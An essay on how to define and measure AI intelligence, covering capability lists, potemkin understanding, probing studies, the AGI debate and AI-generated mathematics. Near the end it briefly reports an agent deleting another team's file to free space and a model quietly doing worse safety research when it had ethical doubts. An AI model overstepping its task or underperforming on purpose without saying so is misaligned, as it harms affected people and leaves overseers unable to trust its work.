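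Adding up the scores can also hide a weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in memory would score 90%, although a person with that profile would need constant care. The formula Imas and colleagues use for a firm's competence would give such a system zero, because it penalises weakness in any skill. Which formula is better depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which varies by task.

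In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed another list of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Learning, which is central for Chollet, is only one of the ten. The researchers proposed giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, to show where each system falls in the range of human scores. Several of the faculties had no good tests, so DeepMind offered prizes for new ones.

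Both lists come from the study of human minds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we shouldn't expect AI to follow this pattern. An AI can be far better than people in one area and far worse in another, and can combine a brilliant insight with a mistake that hardly any human would make. They call this "strange intelligence", and think that representing it with a single number requires an arbitrary choice of how much weight to give each ability.

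They therefore say that neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ score shows whether a system has great general intelligence. A company shouldn't assume that a model can read a clock because it solved a hard equation, or ignore its mathematical ability because it misread a clock.

There is some evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that scores on different tests tended to go together across nearly 600 language models, so one number can convey a fair amount of information. But those tests mostly covered knowledge and reasoning in text, and GPT-5's zero for memory shows how much such a number can leave out. Their argument also allows some rankings, because if one system is better than another at everything, no choice of weights will reverse the order.

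They reject the formula that turns the goal-based definition into a single score, but not the definition itself. They describe general intelligence in nearly the same words as Legg and Hutter.

### Is learning a different idea?

Chollet's definition has much in common with the work definitions. Skill is one of the factors he multiplies, so a system that learns quickly but never becomes good at anything scores zero, and testers measure skill by what the system gets done. Yudkowsky also divided results by the resources used, and practice could be counted as another resource, like electricity or labor.

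But the amount of practice someone needed for one task is better evidence of how they will do on a new one than the other resources they used. If a carpenter needed a thousand attempts to get a chair right, a customer has good reason to go elsewhere for a boat. She would learn little about whether he could build one from how much electricity he used on the chair.

The two kinds of definition can also give opposite results for the same person. In 1985 a brain infection left the British musician Clive Wearing unable to form lasting new memories, but he could still play the piano and conduct a choir. His performance showed a rare ability, but he would have scored almost nothing on a test of learning new facts. A two-year-old learns new words very quickly but couldn't hold a job. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence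 reduces to learning skills efficiently, but accepts that such learning is one sign of it. That seems right, since most people would see intelligence in both Wearing's playing and the child's talk.

For someone buying an AI system, the choice between the definitions depends on how much the work will change. The two systems that sort complaints are worth the same to a company whose categories never change. If the company adds a new category every month, one system will need about ten examples to learn each new category, and the other may need thousands.

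## Finished work as evidence of understanding and reflection

Employers seldom know how a job will change, so they look for signs that a worker understands it. An accountant who understands why a firm spreads the cost of a van over several years can work out what to do about the cost of a website. One who has only memorised the rule for vans will fill in this year's form just as well, so an employer can't tell from the form which of them understands the rule.

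An employer could test whether the accountant understands the rule by asking why it exists, introducing an unfamiliar asset, or rewording an old question. The employer could also check whether the accountant admits to being unsure at the right moments. These are tests of behaviour, so they won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Searle that perfect behaviour could come without understanding. But they can distinguish between workers whose finished forms look alike, and researchers have tried versions of each on AI.

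### Defining a haiku and writing one

Teachers often take a correct definition as a sign of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

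Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A language model might misinterpret the concept in a way no human does, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. If models are capable of it, exams written for people aren't valid tests of what models understand.

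"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time on each task. When judging whether an example was genuine, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this result as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

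Nobody gave the same tasks to people, though. Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of mistakes that, in their view, no one who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write a passable one. The researchers better address a related worry, that one correct definition may be too little to show understanding. When they also required several correct judgments of examples first, the models did only modestly better on further examples.

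They also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier answer about 32% of the time. For o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, the figure was only 1% or 2%, so even in 2025 this kind of incoherence wasn't a fixed feature of language models. But o3-mini did much worse on a longer test, in which each model wrote related questions, answered them and marked the answers. Its marks were wrong about a third of the time, although a mistake in either answering or marking counted against it.

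### Easy questions

All of those models are now out of date, and the best current ones rarely fail such elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got wrong, and reviewers kept only those where a failure would look absurd.

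The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. One weaker model scored 80 percentage points lower under the strictest way of scoring the groups than under the most lenient.

For the best models, much of the drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. So the 86% needn't mean that the model doesn't fully understand what a third letter is. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. Such mistakes needn't show a lack of understanding either, since someone who misreads a neon sign without their glasses still understands colours and letters.

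That makes the exam a better measure of reliability than of understanding. Reliability may be what a buyer needs most, since an agent that handles invoices with 97% accuracy will get about 30 in every 1,000 wrong, and someone has to find those errors.

The marking can also be wrong. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers collected solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models to compare the final answers with the reasoning. Before making that comparison, they closely examined 99 questions from a well-known benchmark and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that understood the physics would have lost marks on those 16 questions.

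### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the internal workings of a language model in ways that they can't examine an accountant's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, written as the names of squares, without the rules or any depiction of the board. The model learned to suggest legal moves more than 99.9% of the time.

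To find out whether the model was keeping track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of the squares. But a probe can pick up patterns that a model never uses, so they changed the activity to represent a black disc as white. The model then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position, which a memorised list of openings wouldn't do.

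An internal model can also be inaccurate even when the output is nearly always right. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, who later co-wrote the potemkin study, and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map its answers implied, they found streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. When they closed 1% of the real streets, so that the model had to find detours, its accuracy fell to 67%.

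Examining a model's internal computation can also test its explanations of its own reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This was a good explanation of addition, but it wasn't how the model had found the answer. People also give false accounts of their own thinking, so asking a person or a model "why?" tells a tester more about their grasp of the subject than about how they reached the answer.

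### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, and that we should stop waiting for evidence of this kind. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

Chen and colleagues consider three levels of evidence, as Erika Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought that language models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, since few humans reach it. Daily Nous'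 *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, that performance on tasks isn't intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen, but hardly anyone would say they had our concept of a person.

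Their best evidence comes from a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the input included a warning about uncertainty. They also cite research in which medical AI stayed accurate when key inputs were missing. This raises much the same worry as a monkey that avoids a trap after the trap has stopped working, because a model that can diagnose a patient without the scan probably isn't relying on the scan.

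These are good reasons to vary a test before trusting the result. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they say that similar behaviour *alone* provides no insight into whether the underlying processes support judgment or reliable generalization. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could have said so far. It would behave intelligently but, Block thought, have the intelligence of a toaster. If a conversation ran to 100 words, and each could sensibly be any of ten, the machine would need 10^100 entries. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nothing that physically exists could work this way, so a system that copes with enough new cases must be doing something better than looking up answers. More varied tests can help to settle how much better.

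Their choice of standard is also odd. They appeal for the original meaning of general intelligence to Legg and Hutter, whose formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them. They also criticise others for redefining AGI in economic terms, but then cite AI's modest effect on productivity as evidence that it isn't general. That effect depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

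The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because companies have attached their own conditions to the second phrase. Almost everyone would agree that a person of ordinary abilities has general intelligence, but such a person wouldn't come close to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

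### Mathematics and its quota of theorems

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that the aim of his profession is to advance *human understanding* of mathematics, and denied that mathematicians were trying to meet an "abstract production quota" of theorems and proofs. He was writing about a field in which finished work should be easy to judge, because a proof is either correct or not and a computer can often check it.

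One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought few of them seriously doubted the theorem, but they wanted to know why it was true and couldn't learn that from a long list of cases.

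His own career was another example. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. His papers were hard to read, and within a few years other people were leaving the field, some because they had heard that he was solving all its open problems. He decided that he had been giving colleagues answers when they also wanted understanding. In his next field he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many more people joined in.

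In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalising and checking the proof. According to an Economist article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, the 166-page write-up contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide.

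Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which others would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories feared that producing true statements ever faster would damage this process.

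On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. They fall into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model answered about 9% of them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

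### Does the model understand its proofs?

These results are strong evidence that the model can apply concepts to new cases. The problems come from areas as different as number theory and statistical physics, and nobody had solved them before, so the model can't have found the solutions in its training data. By the standard of the trap-tube experiments, this is a great deal of understanding.

Its explanations are more uneven. Infobae reports that one mathematician called some of the manuscripts AI garbage, while another found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. A third couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, according to a colleague. A proof may be unreadable because the system doesn't understand what matters in its own argument, or because it does but hasn't been trained to explain it, as was partly true of the young Thurston.

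The model has a worse record of knowing its limits. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, because a wrong sign had invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. The model had presented the faulty argument as a proof. Human mathematicians also mistake faulty arguments for proofs. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 and needed more than a year to repair a gap in it, and no one concluded that he didn't understand number theory.

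Checking the proof in Lean would have caught the wrong sign. But Lean guarantees only that the conclusion follows as written. If engineers want a proof that a bridge can carry any lorry up to 40 tonnes, but the formal statement has 40 kilograms, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. A person or another machine has to understand what the statement was meant to prove.

### Do people still understand?

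Whether a model understands its results is a separate question from whether any human does. A model that understands fluid mechanics deeply could still produce results that baffle every mathematician. A student could also learn from a clear proof printed by a program that understands nothing.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned this second question into a rule. It used to treat a good paper as enough. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that people can now use AI to generate a paper on an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. They worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. They also expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800, and perhaps many more without new rules.

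Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, and each paper needs a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute talk in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors can use AI for the paper and the slides, but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A finished paper no longer shows that somebody understood the result, so it is sensible for the organisers to ask authors to show their understanding directly. But nobody can interrupt a video, so an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote and sound much like the accountant who memorised the rule for vans. A ten-minute conversation would be harder to fake, though holding more than a thousand of them would take a long time.

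The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians, accepts that some results will arrive before anyone understands them. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that a company releasing such results should help fund the work of understanding them, without directing that work, and should report how many comparable problems its model failed to solve. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) denied that the October release advanced mathematics at all, calling it "a demonstration of power". That is hard to accept for the results that computers have checked, because a new theorem adds to knowledge even if nobody asked for it.

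Some mathematicians think their colleagues demand too much understanding. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He points out that the human classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages that no individual could fully absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. In his view, understanding is partly a luxury. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and now people with no expertise can do it with a satellite receiver.

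The comparison works well for someone who only wants to use a result, such as a sailor who needs a position but not the theory behind it. It works less well for someone who became a mathematician to know why things are true. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. Taking a helicopter makes sense for a rescue team but not for a climber.

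Working on a problem also trains the person doing it, even if they don't solve it. In Gowers (2026), *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers remembers trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He got nowhere, and a test that scored only the finished proof would have given him zero. But he wrote out the cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next are 6 and 6. He found that higher powers also end in a constant, and that the constant is always the product of the whole numbers up to the power, which for cubes is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

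M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but thinks the medallists are not critical enough of their own institutions. Universities hire people by counting papers, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. This is a fair criticism, and it means that mathematicians had adopted a work definition long before AI companies promoted one to them.

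### Judgment

Someone can understand a job completely without asking whether it is worth doing. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to explain what is missing from such understanding by distinguishing reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do very well. Judgment is deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. It requires knowing that one's picture of the world is only a picture, and caring whether it is right.

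Suppose a navigation program sends a driver down a flooded road because its map shows a road there. A driver with judgment looks at the water. Smith thinks such a driver is answerable to the world itself, and he borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". He doesn't claim that only human beings could have judgment. He fears that people will hand over tasks that need judgment to systems that can only reckon, and will then come to expect only reckoning from each other.

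A navigation program with a camera could also stop at the water, so better sensors and wider knowledge would meet part of Smith's requirement. The part about caring is harder to define, but caring should affect what a system does when nobody is checking. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space did its task but evidently gave no weight to the people who needed the file.

The psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, want to build such qualities into machines. Their 2024 paper, "Imagining and Building Wise Machines", describes wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that resist analysis because they are ambiguous, new or too complicated to calculate. People handle these problems with rules of thumb and metacognition, which DeepMind counts among its ten faculties. Metacognition includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge,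 considering other viewpoints and deciding which rule of thumb suits the case. One of the paper's examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

This proposal is practical because a tester can check whether a system asks for help when it should. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them, and researchers can score a model's confidence in the same way. The confident verdicts on doubtful news sources would have scored badly. However, metacognition doesn't guarantee good aims, since a burglar can also recognize which locks he can't open and call in a specialist.

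Machines may already weigh the purpose of their work to some extent. GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research in the runs where its reasoning contained ethical doubts. OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of those tasks. If the doubts caused the poor work, the model was responding to the purpose of the task, which people have often said machines can't do. But it responded badly by handing in poor work without saying why, which would be poor judgment in an employee even if conscience motivated it.

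### *Antiqua et Nova*

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, distinguishes doing intelligent work from being intelligent. It observes that AI researchers use the word "intelligence" in a functional sense, judging a system by whether it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. For the Church, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It involves a body, relationships with others and a desire for truth and goodness, so a person can learn from an illness or a reconciliation. On this view, AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

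The note also warns that treating the two as equivalent encourages people to value each other by the work they can do. The note bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, which many readers don't share. Those readers can still accept the warning, because a person's worth could rest on something other than work or God.

The note is less persuasive about what a body adds to intelligence. Illness teaches some people patience and makes others bitter, and a machine might learn about either from what they write. Reading about an illness isn't the same as having one, but that is a difference in experience, and the authors would need a further argument to show that a being without that experience lacks intelligence.

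### Another task, or no test at all

In 1950 Turing discussed a list of things that people said machines would never do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noticed that critics were unimpressed when someone described how a machine could do one of them, because any such method seemed too mechanical to count.

Defenders of the work definition can pose a dilemma to anyone who wants to add understanding, judgment or wisdom to it. If the added quality affects what a system does, a tester can devise a task that reveals it, and it becomes another kind of work. Otherwise, no test will detect it, and a buyer needn't care about it.

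Much of the research supports the first half. Critics complained that machines could define a concept but not use it, went wrong when the question changed and didn't admit doubt. Researchers now publish scores for how well machines do on each of these. But the tasks they use are unlike the ones that companies usually count, because someone has to interfere with the work by rewording the question, removing the scan or closing a street. An employer who receives only the finished documents won't see how the machine handles such changes, even if every document is excellent.

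The dilemma also assumes that all evidence comes from tasks. Li and colleagues learned that their model tracked the board when they changed its internal representation of the board, not from its legal moves alone. A defender can call this another test of behaviour, since they still had to watch which move came next. But it isn't a task anyone would want done, and it shows how the model does the tasks people do want.

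The second half of the dilemma is weaker still, because something can matter a great deal before anyone knows how to test for it. Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be limp, so anaesthetists give a paralysing drug. Occasionally a patient wakes during the operation but can't move or speak, and so behaves exactly like one who is unconscious. Doctors who took this possibility seriously eventually found a test. They put a tight cuff around one forearm before giving the drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the hand, so a patient who is awake can still squeeze with it.
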